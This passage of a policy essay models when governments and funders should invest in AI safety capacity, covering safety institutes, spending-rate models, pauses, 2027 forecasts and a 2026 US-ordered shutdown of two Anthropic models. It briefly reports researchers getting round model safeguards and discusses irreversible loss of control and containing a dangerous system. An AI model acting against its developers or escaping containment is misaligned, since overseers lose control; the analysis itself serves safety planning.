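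Such rules also have problems. Somebody has to judge whether a rule's condition has been met, and the people best able to do so work in the core, whose budget would grow if the answer were yes. A second body should probably confirm the finding. If the danger takes a form that nobody listed, a rigid rule does harm by leading people to think all is well. A company's board or a legislature can also usually rewrite a commitment it has made.

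The rule should also favour expansion, because a trigger that requires near-certainty would defeat the purpose of having the core. Adner and Levinthal worry mostly about projects that go on too long, which is the more expensive mistake for a business. For a safety core, failing to expand when the danger is real is the worse mistake. In the example, it forfeits a net benefit of 72, while expanding without need wastes 8. On these figures, a government that will get no second chance should expand after an ambiguous warning if it thinks there is more than a 10 per cent chance that the danger is real.

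### What a core would contain for AI

National AI safety institutes are the closest existing examples of a standing core. Britain's began in 2023 as a government taskforce with £100 million, became the AI Safety Institute later that year, and was renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025. Its staff test advanced models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological or cyber attacks, and study how well safeguards work. They have also released their testing software for anyone to use. Developers gave the institute early access to models under voluntary agreements, and in 2024 it and its American counterpart tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

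An institute like this avoids the problem that ruined the American vaccine sites, because AI companies release new models so often that evaluators always have work. It is the same kind of work they would do in an emergency, so it keeps procedures current. It also gives skilled people a reason to stay, although the institute still has to compete with AI companies' salaries. In terms of the worked example, an evaluation team's ability to detect danger probably decays slowly as long as the team has access to the latest models.

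Testing a model before release does not build the ability to respond to an emergency, because it gives nobody practice in finding copies of the model on rented servers or getting a cloud company to shut them down at night. The British institute began as a testing and research body, without legal power to demand access to a model or order a shutdown. A government whose only standing capacity is such an institute may be in Emergent's position, with plenty of experience but none at the scale the emergency requires.

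By the test in the worked example, the core should hold whatever is cheap and slow to arrange, such as security clearances, which can take months. It should also hold agreements with developers and cloud companies about whom to call and what they will do, and emergency orders that lawyers have drafted and ministers could bring into force. A secure facility large enough to study one leading model costs more, but it belongs in the core because a government would struggle to set one up at short notice. The core could also include a list of outside specialists who already have clearance and have agreed to come when called. Most of the processors, the extra offices and the larger staff can wait for the warning, provided that the government has arranged in advance where they will come from.

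The least certain number here is q, the chance that the expanded capacity will be ready in time. The US government learned whether its vaccine capacity would be ready only during a pandemic, when any shortfall would do serious harm. An institute could find out earlier by holding a yearly unannounced exercise in which it must bring in its outside specialists, take custody of a model and get a practice shutdown order to a cloud company. If that takes three months when the plan allows three weeks, the core is worth much less than assumed.

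## The case for saving resources until safety work is more productive

So far the main reason to wait has been that a government may learn the danger is small. But even a government certain of the danger might do well to wait if its money would achieve more later. Researchers who can examine a dangerous system may learn more in a month than others learned in years of guessing what it would look like, and money invested in the meantime will have grown. This argument comes mostly from charitable funders and researchers, who must spread a limited budget or a single career over many years.

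With the worked example's illustrative numbers (p = 0.2, L = 100, I = 10), the government should build now unless capacity begun at the warning has at least a 60 per cent chance, q, of being ready in time. Suppose that safety work becomes twice as productive by then, so the same capacity costs 5 instead of 10. The threshold falls only to 55 per cent, because a government that waits has just a 0.2 probability of having to pay. Now suppose the cost stays at 10, but capacity built today fits the eventual danger so poorly that it averts a loss of only 60. Building now is then worth 0.2 × 60 − 10 = 2, and waiting is better whenever q is above 20 per cent. The risk of preparing for the wrong danger can therefore be a strong reason to wait, much stronger than the prospect of cheaper safety work.

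### What to do early and what to leave for later

Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, calls this fear "nearsightedness". The further away a danger is, the less anyone can tell about its form or how to reduce it. Someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer may find that a different risk mattered more, that regulation was a better approach, or that mainstream AI researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord, a philosopher, sets four considerations against it:

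| Consideration | How it affects timing | Favours |
|---|---|---|
| Nearsightedness | Work on a distant danger may address the wrong problem | Later work |
| Course setting | A change of direction saves more the sooner it happens | Early work |
| Self-improvement | Training and better organisation pay off for longer | Early work |
| Growth | Early recruits bring in more recruits, and invested money grows | Early work |
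| Serial depth | Some research has stages that must follow one another | Early work |

Most of the considerations in the table favour early work, but only of certain kinds. Ord concludes that people should begin by recruiting, raising money, gaining skills and influence, and deciding what to aim for, and should leave most research on specific risks until later. Nearsightedness is less of a problem for money and political influence because people can redirect them. He thinks it plausible that specific research done decades ahead has less than a tenth of the value it would have later, while early effort spent on growth could be worth ten times as much as the same effort later. He is least sure about serial depth, since the business examples he knows involve a couple of years at most.

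He makes exceptions for the small amount of early research a field needs to find out whether a risk is credible, earn academic respect, and give new recruits something to join. Evaluation teams, unlike methods for controlling one particular design of AI, fit this advice fairly well because their skills carry over from one model to the next.

Ord assumed a horizon of 25 to 35 years, based on a survey of AI experts. Much of his reason for postponing research no longer applies, because researchers can now study systems far closer to the dangerous ones. By his own reasoning, someone who accepted his argument in 2014 and spent ten years recruiting should have moved on to specific research by now.

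### Preparing for the danger to come early

Doing the research just before the danger arrives requires knowing when it will arrive. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argues that uncertainty about the date is a reason to do more direct research early, and to aim it at the possibility that AI comes soon. Only the people working today can help in that case, whereas many others will have had time to work on the problem if AI comes late.

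His model compares "soon", meaning that roughly human-level AI arrives within 20 years, with "later", meaning 20 to 70 years. Nobody knows how hard the safety problem is, so he assumes that each doubling of the total work adds about the same amount to the chance of solving it. One more unit of work is then worth less the more work the problem will receive in total. This gives

value of soon work / value of later work = (p_S / p_L) × (n_S / n_L) × (r_L / r_S),

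where p is the chance of facing each situation, n is how relevant today's work would be to it, and r is the total work it will receive. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute supplied estimates. The medians for the three ratios were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. They thought early AI less than a quarter as likely as late AI, yet preparing for it was worth about three times as much.

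The result depends on the assumption that today's work doesn't affect how much work others do later. Cotton-Barratt also tried the opposite assumption, that each piece of work attracts more, so the field grows exponentially from its current size. The comparison then depends on how much work each problem has already received. The median estimate was that later AI had received three times as much, so the ratio becomes 0.22 × 3 = 0.66 and work on later AI is about 1.5 times as valuable. He expects the truth to lie between the two versions. Estimates of the ratio of total work ranged from 1.4 to 30, and at 1.4 even the first version would favour work on later AI.

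His "soon" period ends in 2035. If the other medians still hold, even the version with exponential growth favours work on early AI once the chance of AI arriving by then, given that it arrives within the 70 years, exceeds 25 per cent. In 2015 the medians implied a chance of about 18 per cent. Many forecasters would now put it much higher, so both versions favour work on early AI.

### How fast to spend a fund

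Other researchers asked how much of its capital an AI safety fund should spend each year. Michael Dickens's *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* models donors who choose once a decade between paying for research and investing the money. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, arrives at an unknown date. If the donors have paid for enough research by then, everyone survives and the donors can enjoy what remains of the fund; otherwise, everyone dies. The model has six inputs: the starting capital, the return on investments, and the median and spread of both the date of AGI and the amount of research needed.

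If the median date for AGI is about 2050, which was the typical survey answer, the donors should spend at most about 3 per cent of their capital a year. If the median date is ten years away, they should spend 5 per cent a year in the first decade. If it is 100 years away, they should spend nothing for 50 years and then about 1 per cent a year.

Dickens applied the model to people instead of money in a reply to a reader. The model then implied that if the field had 1 per cent of the workers it would need, and recruitment brought a return of 20 per cent a year, everyone should recruit until 2050 and do no research before then. This is the extreme case of Ord's growth argument, and a field that had followed it would have no safety research to draw on today.

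Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, reached a much higher figure. They calculated that funders should spend at least 5 per cent of their capital a year, and up to 35 per cent, at a time when actual spending was at most 3 per cent. Their best average rates for the years 2022 to 2030 were roughly:

| How hard it is to make AGI safe | Even odds of AGI by 2030 | By 2040 | By 2050 |
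|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5 to 6.5% |

In their model, a single funder starts with $4 billion, which grows at 20 per cent a year at first and eventually at 8.5 per cent. The funder can spend it on research and on influence over the companies that build AI. Research loses about 3 per cent of its value each year as AI changes, while influence loses half its value in less than three years. The funder's only aim is to raise the chance that AGI goes well, which starts at 10 per cent in the medium case. The model has about 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook says he spent no more than five minutes on some of his guesses.

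Two assumptions probably explain most of the gap between the models. Dickens's donors value money left over after AGI arrives, whereas Cook and Corlouer's funder does not. Dickens also assumes that money turns into research instantly and at any scale, while Cook and Corlouer assume that doubling a year's research budget yields only 23 per cent more research, so spending everything in one year produces much less. Spending 1 unit of money a year for ten years produces 10 units of research, or a little under 9 after some of it goes out of date. Saving the same payments at 8.5 per cent interest and spending everything in the tenth year produces about 2.2 units.

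They also tested a "fire alarm", a period in which the funder knows that AGI is about to arrive. An alarm six months ahead, during which the funder can spend a tenth of its money, improves the expected outcome by 36 per cent. It also raises the best rate of spending beforehand, which slightly surprised them, since one might expect an alarm to favour saving. This may be because, under their assumptions, doubling the research budget after the alarm yields less than 4 per cent more research, while having done twice as much research beforehand makes the last-minute work 23 per cent more productive.

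The high rates are less robust than the table suggests. When Cook later let most of the inputs vary at random, the best constant rate was 4 to 6 per cent a year, close to Dickens's upper figure. Saving also had a risk that neither model captured well. Cook and Corlouer counted $32.3 billion in the effective altruism movement, the source of much of this funding. Their total included Sam Bankman-Fried's $17 billion fortune, and his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed within weeks of their publication.

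These models are now mostly out of date. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, wrote in November 2026 that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. Dickens's model allows only one decision per decade, so it cannot represent such a short timeline. A fund that spent 35 per cent a year, the highest rate in the table, would still hold 42 per cent of its money after two years, before any investment gains. The funder in Cook and Corlouer's model has no use for money once AGI arrives, so if it were confident that AGI was two years away, it should plan to spend nearly everything by then.

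Forethought's research note *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?* doubts that projects could usefully absorb tens of billions of dollars at short notice. It suggests that people who can do direct work now should focus on the possibility that AI research is fully automated within a few years, while funders may achieve more if automation takes closer to ten. By then, funders might be able to hire AI systems as safety researchers, which would be much easier to scale up than hiring people. This is the best remaining argument for saving. But it depends on a period when AI systems are capable enough to help and people can still control them, and Forethought expects that period to be short if automation comes in 2027.

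### A stock of safety knowledge

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) studies the problem inside AI companies, where computing power, or compute, is the scarce resource. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models the period between the first AI that fully automates software engineering and the first that outperforms top experts at virtually all mental work. In his model, this period lasts 18 months at full speed and has a 75 per cent chance of ending in an irreversible loss of control over AI. Companies give 50 per cent of their compute to making models more capable, 45 per cent to serving customers and 5 per cent to safety research.

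The danger at any moment, which Gan calls the hazard, is

hazard per month = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S).

F is the capability of the best model. h(F) is the danger from each month that a model of capability F is in use, since it may act against its developers' intentions. k(F) is the danger from each step up in capability, since nobody yet knows the stronger model's properties. S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to S halves the danger of every later model, so early research keeps reducing danger long after it is done.

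In this model, a lasting cut in capability research does not make AI safer by itself, because the companies still take every step and spend more months with each dangerous model. In one of Gan's tests, a rule that cuts capability research to 7.7 per cent of compute delays the end of the period by a year. If safety research achieves nothing in the meantime, the rule raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. A year's pause at the start would lower that chance by 4.7 points, even if researchers learned nothing from it. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so the companies then spend less time with each of the more dangerous models. But delay helps far more if researchers use it to add to S.

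Gan asks whether a regulator could promise both to cap the hazard and to delay no advance in capability by more than a year, since a rival could catch up in about that time. The cap is 0.049 a month for three leading companies together, which is a chance of about 5 per cent. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would be 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows, so researchers have to halve its danger almost six times. If they had all the compute, each halving would take 2.9 months and the whole task about 17 months. Development plus a year's delay gives them 30 months, so the regulator cannot keep both promises if safety research is less than 57 per cent as productive as Gan assumes.

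Gan's solution, "learn-then-replay", relies on compute growth. For the first year, the companies put all their compute into safety research and their models do not advance. Compute doubles every six months, so by the end of that year they have four times as much. They can then repeat the original path of development at its original speed with an eighth of their compute instead of half. The rest can go to further safety research, and every advance arrives exactly one year late. This keeps both promises as long as safety research is at least 69 per cent as productive as assumed, a level Gan calls the policy's productivity bound.

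| Policy | Productivity of safety research (1 = as assumed) | Chance of catastrophe | Value of five years' services lost to customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 1 | 75% | 0 |
| Learn for a year, then put all spare compute into safety | 0.69 | 8% | 13% |
| The same | 1 | 2% | 13% |
| Learn for 7.5 months, then share spare compute with customers | 1 | 8% | 4.1% |

The five-year figure of 13 per cent understates how severe the policy is. Customers would receive nothing for two and a half years, and the figure is low only because services are so much more valuable afterwards. Companies that depend on revenue from customers could hardly accept this without outside money. The last row of the table is more realistic, but the regulator could promise it only with good evidence that safety research is as productive as Gan assumes. That evidence would be valuable, but it doesn't exist because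 nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger.

### When a later pause is better

Ord's case for delay can be put in Gan's terms. Early research is worth less if it does not apply to later models, and late research is worth more if stronger models make researchers more productive. Against this, a late start leaves the earlier steps unprotected. If the companies pause development for a month and then carry on as before, the reduction in total hazard is roughly

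m × A − w,

where m is the safety knowledge gained in the month, A is the total hazard still ahead, and w is the hazard from the existing model during the pause. At the start, A is 1.386, which corresponds to a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. With safety research at its usual share of compute, m is 0.086 and w is only 0.002, so the month is worth 0.117. Its value falls as development proceeds. After about month 16 it is negative, because the existing model has become dangerous and little of the hazard is still ahead.

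Gan then compares pauses of a year in which the companies move their capability research compute into safety:

| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge that still applies at the end | Best month to start the pause | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk if it starts at the best time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Tripled | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
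| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Tripled | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

A later pause is clearly better only in the last row, where research becomes more productive and early knowledge also fades. Even there, pausing nine months too soon adds only 3 percentage points of risk. Pausing too late can be much worse. In the main version of the model (the first row), a pause that begins after about month 17 raises the risk. A regulator unsure which row applies should therefore favour the early pause.

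*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper, examines where the compute for safety should come from. In it, companies take the compute from customers rather than from capability research, so capability advances are not delayed. If customers give up 11.5 per cent of the services they would have received during the 18 months, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent if the initial risk is lower. Allowing cuts to capability research as well improves these results by less than one percentage point. The companies should do more of this safety work early, because the knowledge gained then protects against risk for longer and the compute is less valuable to customers while models are weaker.

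This preference for early work depends on the assumption in Gan's model that safety learning is determined by the share of compute researchers receive, not the amount. A 5 per cent share produces as much knowledge at the start as it does 18 months later, when it provides eight times as much computing power. If the amount mattered too, saving would look better, much as it does for a fund whose investments grow. Gan reports that late delays are beneficial in versions of the model where safety research becomes more productive as compute grows.

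The main inputs are judgments by the AI Futures Project, not estimates from data. They include the 18 months, the 75 per cent and the year that a rival would need to catch up. Another is that strict regulation would cut the risk to 40 per cent, which Gan uses to infer how productive safety research is. Others are less pessimistic; surveys of AI researchers, for example, put the median risk at 5 to 10 per cent. A lower starting risk does not change the productivity that the regulator needs, but only because Gan lowers the cap on the hazard in proportion. The model is therefore more useful for showing which assumptions matter than for its percentages.

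### Delaying AI to gain time

Gan's pauses delay AI itself, which is another way to make up for a late start on safety. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when such a delay would be worthwhile for people alive today, leaving future generations out of the calculation. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligent AI might cure most of what kills them. If it raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400, launching it at once would lengthen the average life as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below about 97 per cent (1 − 40/1,400).

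That figure compares launching now with never launching, so, like a positive NPV, it does not show that launching now is better than launching later. When Bostrom assumes that the risk falls as safety research advances, some delay is often best, usually of a few years at most. He expects safety research to progress fastest just after the first system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers can then test the system itself and use its abilities in their work. Progress would be very rapid for some weeks or months, stay fast for about another year, and then slow down. His advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is therefore to develop AI quickly and pause just before full deployment.

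Bostrom also lists ways a pause can backfire. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. Development may move to less careful companies or countries. Chips and algorithms may keep improving in the meantime, so that AI advances suddenly when the pause ends.

The late pause looks much worse in Gan's model. In his full-speed scenario, the final AI system is so dangerous to have in use that pausing at that point would bring more than a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe in the first month. In Bostrom's main model, AI causes a catastrophe only when people launch it, so they can safely study the finished system for as long as they like. Which model is closer to the truth depends on whether anyone can contain such a system while researchers examine it. That would require secure facilities, experienced evaluators and someone with the authority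 to hold back the launch, all ready by the time the system is finished. Bostrom's plan is a reason to postpone some safety research, but it makes early investment in this capacity more important.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in September 2026 that companies should slow the growth of AI capabilities so that efforts to prevent harm can keep up. In November, he announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to allow time to improve the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend) and better protect its weights from theft. No incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work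 to alignment and related projects.

The AI Futures Project estimates that Anthropic's six-week training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. Its response, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), calls Dario's essay a step in the right direction that does not go far enough. The small effect is unsurprising because other companies are still training models and Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research. But Anthropic still gains the full six weeks to protect its next model, and that is the better measure of the delay if the main worry is that someone will steal that model.

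Amodei also proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using each new model in their own AI research. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates, using the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. The effect is limited because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Anthropic's own 14-day wait would produce a 37-day delay if every company adopted it. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, which he thinks could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland believes making the risk very small would take many years and probably an international agreement.

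The worked example illustrates how much delaying the danger would matter to a government with no capacity yet. Suppose that building capacity takes two years and that the danger arrives, on average, two years after the warning. The chance of being ready, q, is then 37 per cent. If companies and governments can hold the danger off for one more year after the warning, q rises to 61 per cent, which is just enough to make waiting as good as building now. A six-week delay raises q only to 39 per cent, and a three-day delay raises it by less than a fifth of a percentage point.

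## How much warning there would be, compared with how long preparation takes

Whether a government should build safety capacity now or wait for a warning depends mostly on q, the chance that capacity will be ready in time if work on it starts when the warning comes. With the worked example's illustrative numbers, the government should wait only if q is at least 60 per cent. Estimates of q differ widely because the danger may arrive without warning, the government may ignore a warning, or the capacity may take too long to build.

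Suppose the danger is real. Let w be the chance that a recognisable warning comes first, a the chance that the government acts on it, and t the chance that building then finishes in time. Waiting is worth

p × w × a × (tL − I).

A government that gets no warning, or ignores it, does not spend the 10 on building. If all three chances are 1, waiting is worth 18, as before. If w and a are both 0.7, waiting is worth 0.2 × 0.49 × 90 = 8.8 even when building is instant, which is less than the 10 from building now.

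| Warning comes (w) | Government acts (a) | Building finishes in time (t) | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 18 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 13.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 9.7 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 | 8.8 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 3.9 |

If the three chances are equal, each must be about 83 per cent for waiting to be as good as building now. If the loss is 1,000 instead of 100, waiting is as good only if w × a is at least 96 per cent, even when building is instant.

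The comparison assumes that capacity built today works without a warning or further decision. This is reasonable for a team that tests every new model, but not for an emergency team that someone has to call out. If the emergency team needs the same warning and decision, building it now is worth 0.2 × 0.49 × 100 − 10 = −0.2. Missed and ignored warnings are therefore a reason to build capacity that runs all the time, but they weaken the case for capacity that is idle until a minister decides to use it.

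They also reduce the value of the standing core, from 12.4 when every warning came and the government always acted to 5.1 when w and a are both 0.7. But a core that includes evaluators should produce warnings as well as respond to them. If it raises w to 0.95 and a to 0.9, it is worth 10.3, slightly more than building everything now.

### How long safety measures take

The lead times of a few safety measures are roughly known. In April 2023, Britain announced the taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute, and the institute published its first test results 13 months later, in May 2024. That is fast for a government, but the institute had plenty of money and the prime minister's support.

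The European Union began with legislation. Drawing on New York Times reporting, Parekh (2026) writes in *AI* that the EU proposed its AI Act in early 2021 and adopted it in 2024, but appointed the Act's 60-member scientific panel on the most advanced models only in June 2026. The European Commission's AI safety unit has about 40 people. Technical standards under the Act have also been slow. The Commission requested them from European standards bodies in May 2023, and the bodies missed the April 2025 deadline.

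Protecting model weights from theft by a state is harder still. A RAND team wrote in 2024 that no developer could yet withstand the most capable states' top-priority operations, and that reaching that level of security would take years of investment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, two and a half years later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) still expect that China could probably steal the recipe for training a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the weights too.

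The new encryption standards discussed below had the longest of these lead times. The US standards agency, NIST, called for proposals in December 2016 and published the first three standards in August 2024.

The table compares these times with the warning a government would need, using the earlier formula t = e^(−T/m), where T is the lead time and m is the average warning lead. The third column assumes that a warning always comes and the government always acts on it, so waiting is justified only if t is at least 0.6.

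| Measure | Lead time | Average warning lead needed to justify waiting | Chance of finishing if the average warning lead is 1 year | If it is 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British evaluation institute | 13 months | 2.1 years | 34% | 81% |
| Weights secure against leading states | Over 2.5 years | Over 4.9 years | Under 9% | Under 61% |
| EU scientific panel, from the first proposal of the Act | About 5 years | 10 years | Under 1% | 37% |
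| New encryption standards | 7 years 8 months | 15 years | Under 1% | 22% |

The table records how long each measure took, and an urgent effort could be faster. No AI company has devoted all its resources to protecting its model weights, and a frightened legislature can pass a law in weeks. On the other hand, an institute that can publish test results can't necessarily manage an emergency, so building the capacity that matters may take longer than 13 months. The table is probably most reliable about which measures take longer than others. A government could reasonably wait for a warning before enlarging a testing team, but waiting to start on standards would work only if it could see the risk coming extraordinarily far ahead.

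### Forecasts for 2027

Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean an AI so good at research that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without it. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Lifland and colleagues' main evidence comes from METR, which measures what AI models can do. METR estimated that Anthropic is making progress at about twice the historical rate, though it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI itself causes about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a speed-up by November 2026 below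 4 per cent.

They then projected forward in several ways. A straight-line extension of the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", or skill at choosing what to investigate, gives July or September 2027. Extending the growth in staff's own estimates of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. Their full model, in which better AI also speeds up the next round of research, gives February 2027 if they keep only the runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up.

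The methods share much of their data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The forecasts have also been unstable. Daniel Kokotajlo moved his estimate for AGI from about 2027 to about 2030 in late 2025. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then brought forward his date for AI that can replace a company's software engineers, an easier milestone, from late 2029 to mid-2028. Governments cannot get a precise date from forecasts that shift by a year or more every few months, although the revisions in 2026 have all been towards earlier dates.

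A second piece of evidence is the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models, which the company published in November. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. As Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct next word, or part of a word, in a test text. A lower loss means better prediction.

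In the METR analysis *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. This means that the typical probability a model gave to the correct continuation used to rise by about 2 per cent a year and now rises by about 17 per cent.

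It is unclear how much nearer this brings any danger, because predicting code is different from using it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. That reduces the warning time, w, because a government whose tests are too easy won't get a warning it can act on.

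### If the warning has already come

Forecasts like these estimate the time from today until the danger arrives. That equals the warning time only for someone who accepts today's evidence as the warning. Such a person has no further warning to wait for, and the remaining question is which preparations can still be finished before the danger arrives.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) conclude in the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that many of the preparations they describe "may not mature in time" under the shortest credible timelines, by which they mean forecasts from heads of AI companies of human-level AI by 2026 to 2029. They advise starting immediately and prioritizing whatever can be done quickly.

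The worked example supports this advice. Suppose the danger, if real, is on average one year away. A measure that takes three months has a 78 per cent chance of being ready, and starting it today is worth 0.2 × 78 − 10 = 5.6. A measure that takes 13 months has a 34 per cent chance and is worth −3.2. If the loss is 1,000, the slower measure is worth 58 and the government should start it too. But an eight-year standards programme has almost no chance of being ready and would be a waste of money even with the larger loss. People who think advanced AI is 10 or 20 years away have the best reason to start one.

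RAND's finding is a judgment based on forecasts that the report itself questions, since nobody has a track record of predicting AGI. The report also presents the counterarguments that money spent on a speculative scenario is not available for present problems, and that anyone can justify almost any spending by pointing to a bad enough catastrophe. It resolves the conflict by favouring things that are useful on any timeline, such as technical expertise in government and the ability to evaluate models.

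### The sceptics' best argument

The best current argument against short timelines is that AI progress has sped up, but the speed-up is not self-reinforcing. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist makes this argument in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread that is still running, by looking at each company separately on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length. Anthropic's rate also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. Before and after its rate doubled, each company's progress was close to a straight line.

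If AI were increasingly speeding up AI research, one would expect the rate of progress to keep rising. Instead, it seems to have doubled once at OpenAI and once at Anthropic. AI coding agents were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's doubling. The same change in training could explain both doublings, so it is odd to credit coding agents with Anthropic's.

Another pseudonymous writer, gw (2026), makes a similar case about the loss data in *gw's Shortform*. gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem in early 2026 and applied two years of accumulated research at once, with plenty of unused computing power. Loss would then fall steeply until the backlog was used up. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, which fits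 this explanation. He also reports, but doubts, the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement.

METR has also noticed that the loss breaks from its trend while two broad indices of ability, including ECI, do not, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. A sevenfold acceleration in loss has not brought a matching acceleration in what models can measurably do. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

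These arguments count heavily against the February 2027 forecast, which relies on AI speeding up its own development. They count less against forecasts for later in 2027, because progress at the new, faster rate would get there fairly soon even without further acceleration. For those later forecasts to be wrong, the rate would have to fall back, or today's AI would have to be further from replacing researchers than METR's estimates imply. The second seems quite possible, since some of the evidence is what staff say about their own productivity.

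Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes a middle position. He considers METR's findings strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then accelerate to superintelligence, because researchers may run short of computing power for experiments. This matters for t because, if progress slows after AI takes over the research, governments would have longer to act after a sign that nobody could miss.

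Doubting that dangerous AI will arrive soon is not by itself a reason to wait. Suppose AI becomes dangerous only in 2047, the median date for human-level AI in the large survey of AI researchers that RAND cites. If the first clear warning comes in 2046, a government that waited for it has one year to prepare, just as it would if both dates were twenty years earlier. A later date gives more time only to those who start before the warning. The case for waiting also depends on progress being slow after the warning.

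Even a very long warning would not justify delaying every kind of preparation. With an average warning lead of 20 years, t is 95 per cent for an evaluation institute and 68 per cent for something that takes as long as the encryption standards. Waiting is better for the institute if w × a is above 59 per cent. For the slower project, w × a would have to be above 86 per cent, and few governments have a record that justifies that much confidence.

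### A shutdown within a day

In June 2026 the US government acted quickly on a warning about AI (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). Security researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way round the safeguards of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the Treasury secretary. On Friday 12 June, about 24 hours after the scramble to respond began, the Commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter saying that it needed a licence to provide either model to any foreign person anywhere.

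The restriction covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company concluded that it could comply only by switching the models off for everyone, and they stayed off for 18 days. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. It is still unclear whether anyone outside Amazon had checked the flaw.

The legal basis was uncertain. The government relied on a 2018 export control law and on rules that treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. It is unsettled whether these apply to someone typing questions into a model on an American server, because the software never leaves the country. On 23 June one of Anthropic's customers sued.

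This is good evidence that *a* can be high even under an administration hostile to AI regulation, but much weaker evidence about *t*. The government built nothing in those 24 hours. It used a power that Congress had created eight years earlier for another purpose. The company obeyed, and it could withdraw its models because they ran on servers it controlled. The same letter would have achieved nothing against a model whose weights were already public.

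The government lacked people who could test Amazon's claim and a remedy narrower than a worldwide shutdown, both of which take longer to build. Rasser wants a permanent agency that has them. He notes that some observers took the order for retaliation because the Pentagon had been in a public quarrel with Anthropic since March. A trusted evaluation team could have established whether the flaw was real.

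A blunt tool also lowers *a* in less dramatic cases. A government that can only do nothing or switch off a product that many people use will want strong evidence before it acts, and early warnings seldom provide it. RAND observes that AI has already passed several milestones that would once have seemed remarkable, such as professional examinations, and that policy changed little in response to any of them. A later section discusses why warnings go unheeded.

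### Encryption standards that were ready

Cryptography offers a good example of early preparation. Most of the encryption that protects the internet relies on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in a reasonable time. Mathematicians have known since 1994 that a large enough quantum computer could solve some of them. NIST began work on replacement encryption in 2016, although nobody had such a computer or knew when anyone would.

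NIST received 82 proposals for cryptography designed to resist quantum computers, and spent years inviting people to break them. In 2022, more than four years into the review, researchers broke two of the remaining candidates using ordinary computers, one over a weekend and the other in about an hour. A two-year review could have adopted either. NIST published the first three standards in August 2024.

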